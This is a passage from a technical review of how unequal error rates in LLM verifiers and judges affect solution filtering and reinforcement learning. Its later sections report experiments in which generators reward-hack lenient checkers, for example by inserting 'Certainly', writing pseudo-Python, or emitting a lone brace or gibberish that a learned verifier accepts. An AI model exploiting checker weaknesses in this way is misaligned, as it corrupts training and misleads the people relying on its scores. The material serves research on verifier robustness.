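A positive bias means that the verifier accepts more solutions than are correct. A verifier with zero bias can still be more accurate on one class than the other. If 80 of 100 solutions are correct and the verifier makes 8 false rejections and 8 false acceptances, its bias is zero, but its TPR is 90% and its TNR is 60%.

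The base rate can also produce misleading trends in signed bias. In *Verification Mirage*, the study of medical image questions, each 10-point rise in a verifier's overall error went with a 12.3-point rise in signed bias. The false acceptance rate rose by only 3.3 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.116). Much of the trend in bias could be a side effect of the base rate. When a model answers more questions wrongly, there are more wrong answers to accept, which raises both the verifier's error and its bias. In the table above, the verifier has the same TPR and TNR on both test sets, but its error rises by 36 points and its bias by 42, or 11.7 points of bias for every 10 of error.

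The skewness measure compares the differences between verdicts and labels across every pair of solutions. Andrade and colleagues give it in a general form, and *Verification Mirage* gives the version for yes/no verdicts. With FA for the number of false acceptances and FR for the number of false rejections:

skewness = (FA − FR)² / [FA² + FR² + (number of right verdicts) × (FA + FR)]

Skewness is zero when false acceptances and false rejections are equally numerous and 1 when every verdict is wrong in the same direction. Andrade and colleagues read positive values as a sign of overly generous rewards, but the numerator is a square, so a verifier that is much too strict also gets a positive value. Skewness also mixes the direction of the errors with their number. If all the errors are false acceptances, it equals the overall error rate, so it is low for a verifier that makes very few mistakes,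 even though they all go the same way. TPR and TNR are more informative than either of these summaries, and anyone who has both rates and the base rate can calculate the rest.

### How far to trust a measured gap

If an audit uses 100 correct and 100 incorrect solutions, and the verifier's accuracy is near 80% on each class, each accuracy has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. The gap between them has a standard error of √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points, so its 95% margin of error is about 11 points. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 490 solutions in each class.

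This assumes that the verdicts are independent, which they are not if many of the solutions are to the same problem. Survey statisticians account for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of solutions per problem and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same problem. *Checking the Checkers* reports a correlation of 0.53 among a checker's failures on eight solutions to one problem, and suggests that the problem's difficulty may explain part of it. This makes the design effect 4.7, so 100 solutions give about as much information as 21 independent ones. If the design effect were the same for both classes, the margin of error on the gap would grow from 11 points to about 24.

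The problem is clear in *CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tested verifiers on solutions to the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. A model called Polaris-4B attempted each problem 64 times, giving 1,920 solutions per year. About 470 of its 2025 solutions were wrong, and 192 of those were attempts at three problems that it never solved. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, had a gap between its accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions of 21 points in 2024 and 51 points in 2025. The gap for Liang and colleagues' own verifier fell from 38 points to 11, so it was larger than GPT-4o's in 2024 but smaller in 2025.

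Errors in the reference labels are sometimes very common, and they can make even a perfect verifier appear to have a gap. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit of 226,000 responses that rule-based checkers had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct. Most of these wrong rejections were due to differences in language, formatting or notation. If such a checker supplied the labels for an audit, a perfect verifier would appear to have a TNR of 61.5%. This problem is less likely with AIME answers because they are whole numbers.

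Labels are harder to define for agents. Andrade and colleagues took their labels from the benchmarks' own scripts, after correcting clear faults in one set of scripts. Some of these scripts are lenient. When the task is to buy the cheapest product of a given type, a script may pass an agent that bought the first search result without comparing prices, because that result happened to be the right product. A careful judge that rejects this run gets a lower TPR. In a test on general questions, Liang and colleagues used GPT-4o with reference answers to label the solutions, and GPT-4o without them as one of the verifiers being compared, so any misunderstanding common to both would count as a correct verdict.

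Pooling solutions from several generators can produce rates that don't describe any of them. On the 2025 problems, GPT-4o's TPR and TNR differed by 2.5 points for a weak generator, Nemotron-1.5B, and by 50.7 points for Polaris. Combining all the solutions would give a TPR of about 77% and a TNR of about 52%, a gap of 26 points. Pooling easy and hard problems can cause the same problem, as with the earlier verifier that ignored the solution and judged only the problem's difficulty. An audit therefore needs to report both rates for each generator and difficulty level, along with the number of solutions and problems used to calculate each rate.

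### The audits side by side

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a short appendix with error counts for a language-model verifier on 500 solutions to problems from MATH-500, a standard benchmark. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimated the error rates of existing reward models from held-out data, and *Checking the Checkers* quotes the estimates for one of them, AceMath-7B-RM.

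| Audit | What the verifier judged | Verifier | TPR | TNR | Class gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Polaris-4B on AIME 2025 | GPT-4o, prompted | 85.1% | 34.4% | +50.7 |
| Liang and colleagues | Nemotron-1.5B on AIME 2025 | GPT-4o, prompted | 60.8% | 58.3% | +2.5 |
| Liang and colleagues | Polaris-4B on AIME 2024 | CLUE, built from equal classes | 89.5% | 51.3% | +38.2 |
| Liang and colleagues | Nemotron-1.5B on AIME 2024 | CLUE, built from equal classes | 72.9% | 87.4% | −14.5 |
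| Cai and colleagues | 500 solutions to MATH-500 problems | A language-model verifier | 69–74% (estimate) | 11–30% (estimate) | +39 to +63 |
| Andrade and colleagues | About 1,300 attempts by web and computer agents | 14 prompted model set-ups | 80–96% | 34–78% | +8 to +62 |
| *Verification Mirage* | Answers to medical image questions | Six models, each checking its own answers | Above TNR in 27 of 30 cases | 29.0% on average | Positive in 27 of 30 cases |
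| *Hard2Verify* | Steps of olympiad solutions | GPT-5, prompted | 94.4% | 78.7% | +15.6 |
| *Hard2Verify* | Steps of olympiad solutions | Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 98.4% | 10.1% | +88.3 |
| *Hard2Verify* | Steps of olympiad solutions | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process verifier | 89.5% | 22.1% | +67.4 |
| *Hard2Verify* | Whole olympiad solutions | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process verifier | 55.6% | 78.1% | −22.5 |
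| *Noise-corrected GRPO* | Correct solutions and artificially corrupted ones | AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 60.8% | 98.0% | −37.2 |

These figures show large gaps and whether each verifier is more accurate on correct or incorrect solutions, but they cannot show the cause, because the verifiers differ in underlying model, training data, instructions and threshold all at once. The companies behind the closed models also do not publish their training data. CLUE is the only verifier in the table whose audit states that it learned from equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gaps may differ in size for current ones.

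### General models as judges

Nearly all the audits of prompted judges point towards over-acceptance. In Andrade and colleagues' study, all 14 set-ups had a higher TPR than TNR. They judged attempts at tasks from VisualWebArena, which imitates shopping and other websites, and OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop software. A different agent was used for each benchmark, and they succeeded 47% and 22% of the time, respectively. GPT-5 had the smallest gap, with a TPR of 86% and a TNR of 78%, and Gemini 2.5 Lite had the largest, at 96% and 34%. In one typical false acceptance, the agent had to buy the cheapest product with a certain feature. It searched for the product, put the first result in the cart and stopped. The judge approved, although the agent had neither compared prices nor completed the purchase.

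The answer options affected the size of the gap. The judges normally chose between "success", "partial success" and "failure", and partial success counted as a rejection. When one judge could choose only between success and failure, its TNR on VisualWebArena fell from 47% to 36%, while its TPR stayed at 90%. It evidently accepted many failures that it had called partial successes when it had that option. On OSWorld, its TNR fell by only 2 points. Two audits of the same model can therefore produce different results because they used different answer options.

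Liang and colleagues write that GPT-4o has a strong optimistic bias as a judge. Their figures support this for Polaris's solutions but not for Nemotron's, where its accuracies on correct and incorrect solutions were within 3 points of each other in both years. This difference would be expected if stronger generators make less obvious errors. GPT-4o did worse when the solutions included the generator's full reasoning. On Polaris's 2025 solutions, it then accepted 69.8% of the correct ones and 72.4% of the incorrect ones. The class gap is 42 points, but the verdicts contain almost no information about correctness. A verifier that accepts 70% of solutions at random has a gap of 40 points, so the gap is hard to interpret without the balanced accuracy.

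On MATH-500, the verifier made 168 false acceptances and 81 false rejections among 500 solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Cai and colleagues report these as "marginal rates" of 33.6% and 16.2%, meaning shares of all 500 solutions. *Checking the Checkers* repeats the percentages without this qualification, so they look like the false acceptance and false rejection rates. The real rates depend on how many of the 500 solutions were correct, which is not given in the appendix. The model's success rate on MATH-500 is given elsewhere in the paper as 52.0%. If that rate applies to these solutions, about 260 were correct, and the TPR would be 69% and the TNR 30%.

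That success rate comes from a rule-based checker, and the appendix lists 52 correct solutions that such a checker wrongly rejected. In one of them, the model answered 0.028672 and the reference answer was the equal fraction 448/15625. Adding these 52 gives about 312 correct solutions, a TPR of 74% and a TNR of 11%. The gap is positive with or without these 52, because it only requires that more than 163 of the 500 solutions were correct. But the verifier was right on only 251 of the 500, hardly better than chance. One solution it accepted miscopied the problem and then repeatedly printed an empty answer box.

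*Verification Mirage* found an average false acceptance rate of 71.0%, and 48.5% of all verdicts were wrong. In one of two follow-up tests, each model answered the question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, and 79.0% of the time it made the same error or one compatible with it. This may help explain the high false acceptance rate, because a verifier that simply compared the answer with a fresh attempt would accept about 79% of the wrong answers, not far from the 71.0% observed.

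In the other test, the researchers replaced the image with the most similar one from the same dataset and type of task. The models still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers and 70.4% of the right answers they had accepted before. So changing the image did little to separate wrong answers from right ones, although some answers may also have been true of the replacement image. The results may also be worse than those for everyday images, because in a smaller comparison, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on medical benchmarks than on general ones.

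*Hard2Verify* has the most reliable labels of these audits. Three models wrote 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems, and 52 annotators, most of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, judged each of the 1,860 steps. Every solution went through one round of grading and three of review. The 23 prompted models differed mainly in how many errors they caught. Their TNR on steps ranged from 10% to 79%, while their TPR ranged only from 84% to 98%. In one example, a solution claimed that an equation held for every input but proved it for only one. The verifier, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

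The grading rules account for some of the false acceptances. A step counts as incorrect if it relies on an earlier error, even when its own reasoning is sound. The instructions to the prompted models included this rule, but a model that missed an early error, or failed to account for it later, would accept several "incorrect" steps in a row, each of which lowers the TNR.

An audit of ordinary solutions can also miss failures that particular wording triggers. *Checking the Checkers* summarises a study that gave judges responses containing only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. Such responses are rare among ordinary solutions, so the rates in the table are weak evidence of how a judge would treat them.

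### Verifiers trained or built for the task

CLUE is the most direct evidence here on balanced data, because Liang and colleagues built it from 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect trajectories for each generator. It works on the generator's internal activations, the numbers that the model computes at each layer as it writes. The steps are:

1. Record the activations at the start and the end of the generator's reasoning, and subtract one from the other.
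2. Average these differences over all the correct trajectories, and separately over all the incorrect ones.
3. Accept a new solution if its own difference is closer to the average for correct trajectories.

Liang and colleagues describe the result as balanced because the verifier had a high TNR on the weaker generator and a high TPR on the stronger one. On the 2024 problems, the verifier's gap was +38 points for Polaris and −14.5 points for Nemotron. The number of training examples in each class cannot explain these gaps. An average over 5,000 trajectories is nearly the same as one over 10,000, so even a very unequal training ratio would have left the rule almost unchanged.

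The accuracy of a rule of this kind on each class depends on how far that class's solutions lie from their average, and in which direction. The rule resembles the earlier example with a cutoff halfway between the means of two classes, where the more spread-out class had more errors. The test solutions may also differ from the training solutions, which came from older AIME problems and an easier collection. The published results cannot separate these two explanations. CLUE has no trainable parameters, so its results show that a gap can occur with a balanced training set, but not how large the gap would be in a fine-tuned language model.

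For process verifiers, the direction of the gap can depend on whether accuracy is measured on steps or on whole solutions. *Hard2Verify* tested six process verifiers, and all had a higher TPR than TNR on steps. When a whole solution counted as accepted only if the verifier accepted every step, five of the six had a higher TNR than TPR. Skywork-PRM-7B, for instance, had a TPR of 51.6% and a TNR of 25.5% on steps, but a TPR of 17.6% and a TNR of 95.9% on whole solutions.

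The reversal is mostly arithmetic. If a verifier accepts each correct step with probability t, independently of the others, it accepts a correct solution of n steps with probability tⁿ. The solutions averaged about nine steps, so Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's TPR of 89.5% on steps would become 0.895⁹, or 37%, on whole solutions. The measured figure was 55.6%, presumably because the model's false rejections were concentrated in some of the solutions. A verifier rejects an incorrect solution if it rejects any of the steps, and this counts as a success even if the step it rejected was correct.

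No single threshold could close both gaps, because closing the gap on steps would require a higher threshold and closing the gap on whole solutions would require a lower one. *Hard2Verify* had already chosen each process verifier's threshold on 100 of the solutions to maximize overall Balanced F1 across its tasks.

Some of the reversals are more certain than others. The published rates for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B are consistent with a test on the other 100 solutions, of which only 18 were correct. The model would have accepted 10 of those 18, so its gap of −22.5 points has a margin of error of about 25 points either way. Skywork-PRM-7B's gap of −78 points is far too large to be due to chance. The gaps for three strong prompted models, GPT-5, GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also changed direction on whole solutions, but they were 10 points or less and were measured on only 42 correct solutions.

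ProcessBench uses a different task: finding the first wrong step or reporting that there is none. It measures accuracy separately on flawed and flawless solutions and combines the two with the Balanced F1 formula. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 78.3% on it. Even if one of its accuracies were 100%, the other would have to be at least 64% to produce that score, so the gap between them is at most 36 points. On the same task in *Hard2Verify* it scores 37.3%, with 55.6% accuracy on flawless solutions and 28.1% on flawed ones. Llama-3.3-70B falls even further, from 58.0% to 2.5%, because it finds the first error in only 1.3% of the flawed solutions. ProcessBench uses easier problems and weaker generators, so a moderate gap there does not rule out a very large one on harder material.

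In this task, the verifier has to identify the first error in a flawed solution, so its accuracy on flawed solutions is not an ordinary TNR. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B objected to some step in 78.1% of the flawed solutions but identified the first error in only 28.1%. A verifier that rejects many flawed solutions for the wrong reason would have a high TNR but low accuracy on this task. Random guessing on a nine-step solution would also score well below the 50% that *Hard2Verify* uses as its baseline for guessing.

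AceMath-7B-RM is the clearest case of a verifier that is too strict. It accepted only 2.0% of the incorrect solutions but rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. The incorrect solutions were artificially corrupted, though, and *Hard2Verify* warns that inserted errors may not resemble the mistakes that models make naturally, and a verifier may spot them much more easily. The TNR could therefore be far below 98.0% on a strong generator's own errors. The low TPR is not affected, because it depends only on correct solutions. A lower threshold might still narrow the gap between the two rates.

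## Experiments on what unequal errors do to selection and training

Most of the audited verifiers are too lenient, and a few, like AceMath-7B-RM, are too strict. Which fault does more harm depends on how the verifier is used. When it filters solutions, false acceptances cause most of the harm. In reinforcement learning, the simplest theory predicts that both errors matter about equally, but experiments show that generators can learn to exploit some false acceptances, which can ruin training.

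### Filtering solutions

Suppose a system keeps every solution that the verifier accepts. With base rate b, the correct solutions it keeps make up b × TPR of all solutions, and the incorrect ones make up (1 − b) × (1 − TNR). The verifier's precision is therefore:

share of accepted solutions that are correct = b × TPR / [b × TPR + (1 − b) × (1 − TNR)]

In the earlier example with obvious and plausible errors, the verifier trained at 1:1 had a TPR of 97% and a TNR of 72%. The table compares it with a verifier that has these two rates swapped and therefore the same balanced accuracy.

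| | TPR 97%, TNR 72% | TPR 72%, TNR 97% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct among accepted, base rate 50% | 77% | 96% |
| Correct among accepted, base rate 10% | 28% | 73% |
| Average attempts until one is accepted, base rate 10% | 2.9 | 10.1 |

On hard problems, most of what the lenient verifier accepts is wrong. The strict verifier is much more reliable but needs over three times as many attempts, which matters if each attempt is a long, expensive agent trajectory.

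Lu and colleagues use precision to compare pairs of generators and verifiers. Their "verifier gain" is the verifier's precision minus the generator's own accuracy. It is the improvement to expect from sampling solutions until the verifier accepts one. Rearranging the formula shows how the gain depends on the two error rates:

verifier gain = b × (1 − b) × (TPR + TNR − 1) / share accepted

If two verifiers have the same balanced accuracy, the one that accepts fewer solutions has the larger gain.

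Lu and colleagues checked the measure on all 144 pairings of 12 models. Each generator had up to ten attempts at a problem, and if the verifier rejected them all, the system kept the last one. Predicted and actual gains correlated more strongly with a limit of ten attempts than with a limit of three, as expected for a measure that assumes unlimited attempts.

The predicted gain can still be wrong if problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a generator solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the lenient verifier judges both. Pooling the solutions predicts a gain of about 27 points. But sampling until acceptance gives a correct answer 97% of the time on the easy problem and 28% on the hard one, a gain of only about 12 points. The pooled figure is too high because more of the accepted solutions come from the easy problem, but the system has to answer both.

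Larger models were more accurate verifiers, but not always more useful ones. Gains were smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when they checked solutions from other model families. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from checking their own solutions. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving, since phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from older families. Gains were larger on mathematics and logic puzzles than on questions that require factual recall.

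Best-of-k selection uses no threshold, so the class gap does not affect it directly. *Checking the Checkers* cites a theoretical result that the accuracy achievable with more attempts depends on how the verifier performs at thresholds so strict that it accepts almost no incorrect solutions. TNR measured at a threshold of 0.5 gives little information about performance at those stricter thresholds.

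### Random errors in reinforcement learning

GRPO, the algorithm that trained *CoVerRL*'s verifier, also trains generators. For a generator, each group consists of attempts at the same problem. An attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

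Suppose the verifier's errors are random, so that it accepts every correct solution with the same probability and every incorrect one with the same lower probability. If acceptance earns a reward of 1 and rejection earns 0, correct solutions earn TPR on average and incorrect ones earn 1 − TNR. The difference is known as Youden's index, J:

J = TPR − (1 − TNR) = TPR + TNR − 1

Subtracting the group's average lowers both by the same amount, so the difference remains. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that after dividing by the standard deviation, the average advantages of correct and incorrect solutions differ by:

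J / √(q(1 − q))

where q is the share of attempts that the verifier accepts. In their theory, the generator improves if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative. A positive J below 1 slows learning but does not change where it ends. They tested this by training a small Qwen model on Python problems with artificially corrupted rewards, and accuracy went from rising to falling as J crossed zero.

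J equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so in this simple model the class gap hardly matters. Training a verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions therefore has the right objective, which is to maximize balanced accuracy. In the earlier example, moving the threshold to make TPR and TNR equal would lower J from 0.69 to 0.62 and slow the generator's learning.

Mirrored error rates are not exactly equivalent, because the standard deviation depends on how many attempts the verifier accepts. On problems that the generator solves 10% of the time, the strict verifier in the table above produces a difference in advantage about 60% larger than the lenient one does. With groups of eight attempts, the gap falls to about 20%, because the strict verifier often rejects all eight and the generator then learns nothing from them. On problems that the generator solves 90% of the time,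 the lenient verifier has the same benefit. A strict verifier should therefore be slightly better early in training, and a lenient one later.

*Checking the Checkers* reports that in Rad and colleagues' experiments at J = 0.3, the generator scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. With a perfect verifier, it scored 20.8. The small difference between the two kinds of error is in the direction the formula predicts for problems the generator usually fails.

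Learned verifiers don't fit this model because they catch some errors much more easily than others. For the verifier in the earlier example, J is about 0.95 if the incorrect solutions are all obvious errors but only 0.06 if they are all plausible ones. Training would quickly remove the obvious errors and then progress very slowly, even though the verifier's J on the original mix was 0.69.

### An experiment with mirrored error rates

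Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, appear to test mirrored error rates directly. They trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with three unit tests each, and deliberately corrupted the test results. They tried 25 combinations of false rejection and false acceptance rates, from 5% to 50%. Each run's score is the highest average reward it reached during training on 90 validation problems, which were graded with uncorrupted tests. Training without test errors scored 0.900.

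| Higher error rate | Lower error rate | Score with more false rejections | Score with more false acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.896 | 0.878 |
| 50% | 15% | 0.860 | 0.886 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.888 | 0.864 |
| 40% | 5% | 0.891 | 0.887 |
| 30% | 15% | 0.893 | 0.893 |

The score is higher with more false rejections in six of the ten mirrored pairs and with more false acceptances in three. Plesner and colleagues warn that the experiment cannot show that either error is generally worse.

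The reason is that they made two random decisions for each group of 16 attempts, instead of deciding separately for each attempt. One was whether to turn every pass in the group into a fail, and the other was whether to turn every fail into a pass. If neither change was made, the group gave the correct signal. If both were made, the signal was reversed. If only one was made, every attempt had the same result, so the group gave no signal about correctness. With rates of 50% and 5%, the signal is correct in 47.5% of groups, reversed in 2.5% and absent in 50%, whichever error has the higher rate. The differences in the table must therefore be almost entirely due to chance, which can evidently change a single run's score by 2 points or more.

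The score also mixes correctness with format. With both error rates at 50%, J is zero, yet the score rose from 0.487 before training to 0.781. The researchers had kept an uncorrupted penalty for answers without a code block, so the model could still learn to include one.

Learned verifiers judge each attempt separately, and errors made separately on each attempt did more harm than errors applied to whole groups. With a 10% chance of reversal, Qwen3-8B reached 0.864 when the chance applied to each attempt and 0.891 when it applied to whole groups.

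Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. A generator trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached 0.871, while one trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge reached 0.704 and then declined, although the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges correctly classified over 90% of the passing tests, so a high TPR was not enough to make training succeed. The smaller judge had lower precision, but this could be partly because its generator produced fewer correct programs. Each judge was used in only one training run.

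### Errors that a generator can learn to trigger

A generator cannot learn to cause random errors, but it may learn to produce a feature that fools the verifier. Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a perfect checker and added rules that made it wrong in specific ways. The table shows how often two models answered correctly after training. Before training, both were right about 20% of the time or less.

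| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Randomly rejects half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Randomly accepts half of incorrect answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
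| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Both kinds of random error give a J of 0.5. False acceptances harmed Qwen slightly more, and false rejections harmed OLMo more, so neither kind was consistently worse.

False rejections tied to a feature did little lasting harm, because the generator learned to avoid the feature. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than with a perfect checker. However, a generator cannot learn to avoid rejection if the verifier rejects everything in some subject, because it receives no useful signal there.

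False acceptances tied to a feature did lasting harm. Once nearly every answer contains "Certainly", nearly every answer receives the full reward, so training does little to improve the generator's arithmetic. The "python" rule was worse because it led the generator to write Python-like code that it could not run and then give an arbitrary number as the answer.

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculated each phrase's "conditional advantage", the average advantage that answers containing the phrase would get from a perfect checker. It is positive if those answers are usually better than the others in their group. They trained a separate model for each of about 60 three-word phrases. Training collapsed when the phrase was common and had a negative conditional advantage. For example, rewarding "reason step by", which appeared in 12.8% of answers at the start, taught the model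 to repeat the instructions without answering, and its accuracy fell to 2%. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but appeared in only 5.9% of answers. The model stopped using it and reached 89% accuracy. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually made accuracy level off too early.

J measured at the start of training can be very misleading. Few answers contained "python" at first, so the checker's false acceptance rate was very low and J was close to 1, but training still collapsed. In another test, accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer did more harm than accepting them on both sides, although the one-sided rule accepted fewer wrong answers.

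The researchers repeated the main results with three random seeds and on a 32-billion-parameter model, but they used only one type of task and added the errors by hand. Learned verifiers are also less predictable than a fixed rule, and when the checker accepted wrong answers containing "python" only half the time, the models did not learn to exploit the error. The generator also matters, because a Qwen model already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" and learned normally.

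### False acceptances that did little harm

Not every repeatable false acceptance is easy to exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained one group of models on MBPP's original unit tests, about three per problem, and another on about 105 extra tests per problem. The main analyses were fixed in advance. The original tests accept some wrong programs, and always the same ones.

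The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on new problems, models trained on the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests and failed the extra ones, and found that about half were definitely wrong. The rest included some that failed because the extra tests were faulty.

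The rate of false acceptances did not grow during training, probably because the wrong programs had little in common. A program that passes three weak tests on one problem usually does not help with the next, whereas adding "Certainly" works on every sum. The experiment used models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 400 training steps, so a stronger model might still find a more general weakness.

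### Verifiers with reliable rejections and unreliable acceptances

Some verifiers are almost always right when they reject a solution but often wrong when they accept one. The two Qwen3 models that flagged only 9–13% of their own wrong olympiad answers are an example. Their published rates imply a TPR above 99% and a class gap of nearly 90 points, but a J of only about 0.1.

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization*, by Xu and colleagues, proposes making rejected attempts less likely without directly rewarding accepted ones. The method penalizes rejected attempts more when more of the group passed, because the generator then seems to have better alternatives. It skips groups in which the verifier rejects every attempt.

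Xu and colleagues compared this method with GRPO on programming, logic and mathematics, using public unit tests, rule checks and the models' own verdicts as verifiers. Their main measure was the share of problems with at least one correct solution in 16 attempts. For Qwen3-4B, this share averaged 46.9% before training, 48.9% after GRPO and 52.9% after the new method. GRPO did better in only one of ten comparisons, Qwen3-8B on the olympiad problems, where the verifier flagged so few errors that the new method had little to learn from.

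The result is different for a single attempt. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Qwen3-4B changed as follows:

| Attempts per problem | Before training | GRPO | Negative-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
| 16 | 41.2% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
| 512 | 51.1% | 48.5% | 67.0% |

Rewarding accepted programs improved single-attempt accuracy far more, even though about a fifth of the programs accepted before training were wrong. It also appears to have narrowed the range of solutions the model tried. Ignoring acceptances is therefore useful only if the generator has several attempts and a way to choose among them.

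These gains don't clearly show that false acceptances harmed GRPO. Training that concentrates on wrong answers can preserve variety even when every verdict is right. A run with a perfect verifier would separate the two effects, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

### A more accurate verifier that trained a worse generator

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether improving a verifier's accuracy improves the generator trained with it. A rule-based checker first compared each answer to a mathematics problem with the answer key, and a language model then rechecked the answers the rules had rejected.

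The rules were over 99% precise but accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, missing equivalent forms such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". Cai and colleagues also describe such misses as a common problem in mathematics that deprives the generator of useful signal. Huang and colleagues measured the effect of these misses by training Qwen2.5-7B with and without a second check by an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model. Adding the check raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%.

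They then fine-tuned this second checker for verification. On a fixed test of answers that the rules had rejected, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall (TPR) from 0.49 to 0.62. But the generator trained with it peaked at only 55.6%. After about 450 training steps, the rewards rose sharply while the answers got worse, according to GPT-4o, the reference judge. The generator had learned to output a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of gibberish, which the verifier accepted as correct.

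The failure was hard to predict from the fixed test, where the verifier's precision and recall on answers from the training problems imply a TNR of about 95% or higher, both before and after fine-tuning. The verifier still accepted a few percent of incorrect answers, which was enough to cause the failure because the generator could find and repeat them. The same failure occurred with "Certainly" and "python", but here it arose in a learned verifier without anyone adding it.

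Testing the verifier with deliberate tricks gave a better, though imprecise, warning of exploitation during training. After fine-tuning, misleading opening phrases fooled the verifier 35.0% of the time, up from 21.7%. Gibberish fooled it 10.6% of the time, down from 20.8%, yet the generator still learned to use gibberish. The original model was also easy to fool, but no generator exploited it during training, perhaps because the generator was too weak to find the tricks. xVerify-3B, which gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning, resisted nearly all the tricks, and its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout training.

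Accuracy on a fixed test is still somewhat useful. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study in which judges with at least 92% accuracy improved the generator, while those with 81% or less made it worse. But such a test cannot distinguish random errors from errors that a generator can learn to repeat.

### Which error costs more

When filtering is meant to produce a reliable set of solutions, false acceptances do more harm than false rejections, especially if few candidates are correct. This follows from arithmetic and needs little experimental support. False rejections mainly increase the number of attempts needed, so they become the larger problem when each attempt takes a lot of compute or the generator rarely finds a correct solution.

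For reinforcement learning, neither error is clearly worse if the errors are random. False acceptances are more dangerous if the generator can learn to trigger them, which is supported by experiments with added errors and with a real learned verifier. False rejections also do harm, since rechecking rejected answers gave a 2.3-point gain, but generators can often learn to avoid them.

The evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. *Checking the Checkers* found that 44 of the 46 training studies it reviewed used a Qwen model, and that most of the tasks were mathematical. It found no training studies of verifiers for agents. The collapse that Shum and colleagues saw while developing SWE-RM is one example from agent training, but their two verifiers differed in several ways. None of these experiments trained the same generator with two learned verifiers that had equal J and opposite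 class gaps, so the effect of the gap itself in reinforcement learning has not been measured.

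## Remedies and how well they have worked

Some remedies for a class gap only make the verifier stricter or more lenient, which trades one kind of error for the other. Others make it better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, so accuracy on one class rises without an equal loss on the other. Either kind can raise TNR, and moving a badly placed threshold can also raise balanced accuracy. The clearest test is therefore to compare TNR at the same TPR before and after the change.

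### Moving the threshold

The easiest remedy is to change the verifier's decision threshold, which needs no retraining. The developer scores labelled solutions that the verifier did not see in training and calculates TPR and TNR at each possible threshold. Depending on the purpose, the developer might then pick the threshold that gives the highest balanced accuracy, makes the two rates equal, or reaches a required TPR such as 95%. Most of the work is in labelling the solutions. As calculated earlier, measuring the gap to within 5 points takes about 490 independent solutions in each class.

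In the theoretical example with 30% plausible errors, raising the cutoff from −0.82 to about 0.13 (equivalently, the score threshold from 0.5 to 0.71) equalises TPR and TNR at 81%. This does not make the verifier better at distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones. TPR falls by 16 points and TNR rises by only 9, so balanced accuracy drops from 84% to 81%.

The new threshold also equalizes accuracy only for the mix of errors on which the developer chose it. If the generator improves and plausible errors grow from 30% to 80% of the incorrect class, TPR stays at 81% but TNR falls to 48%. Choosing the threshold again on the new solutions moves it to about 0.63 and gives 64% accuracy on each class. This is much lower than before because changing the threshold does not make the verifier better at distinguishing correct solutions from plausible errors. Correcting the scores for a new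 base rate does not solve this either, since that correction assumes that the mix of solutions within each class stays the same.

In reinforcement learning, the mix of correct and incorrect solutions can change throughout training. *Checking the Checkers* cites a process verifier that was trained in advance and lost accuracy as the generator trained. A developer who relies on a threshold therefore has to keep labelling recent solutions.

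### Recalibrating the scores

Recalibration turns the verifier's scores into better estimates of the probability of correctness. A common method, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve to labelled examples:

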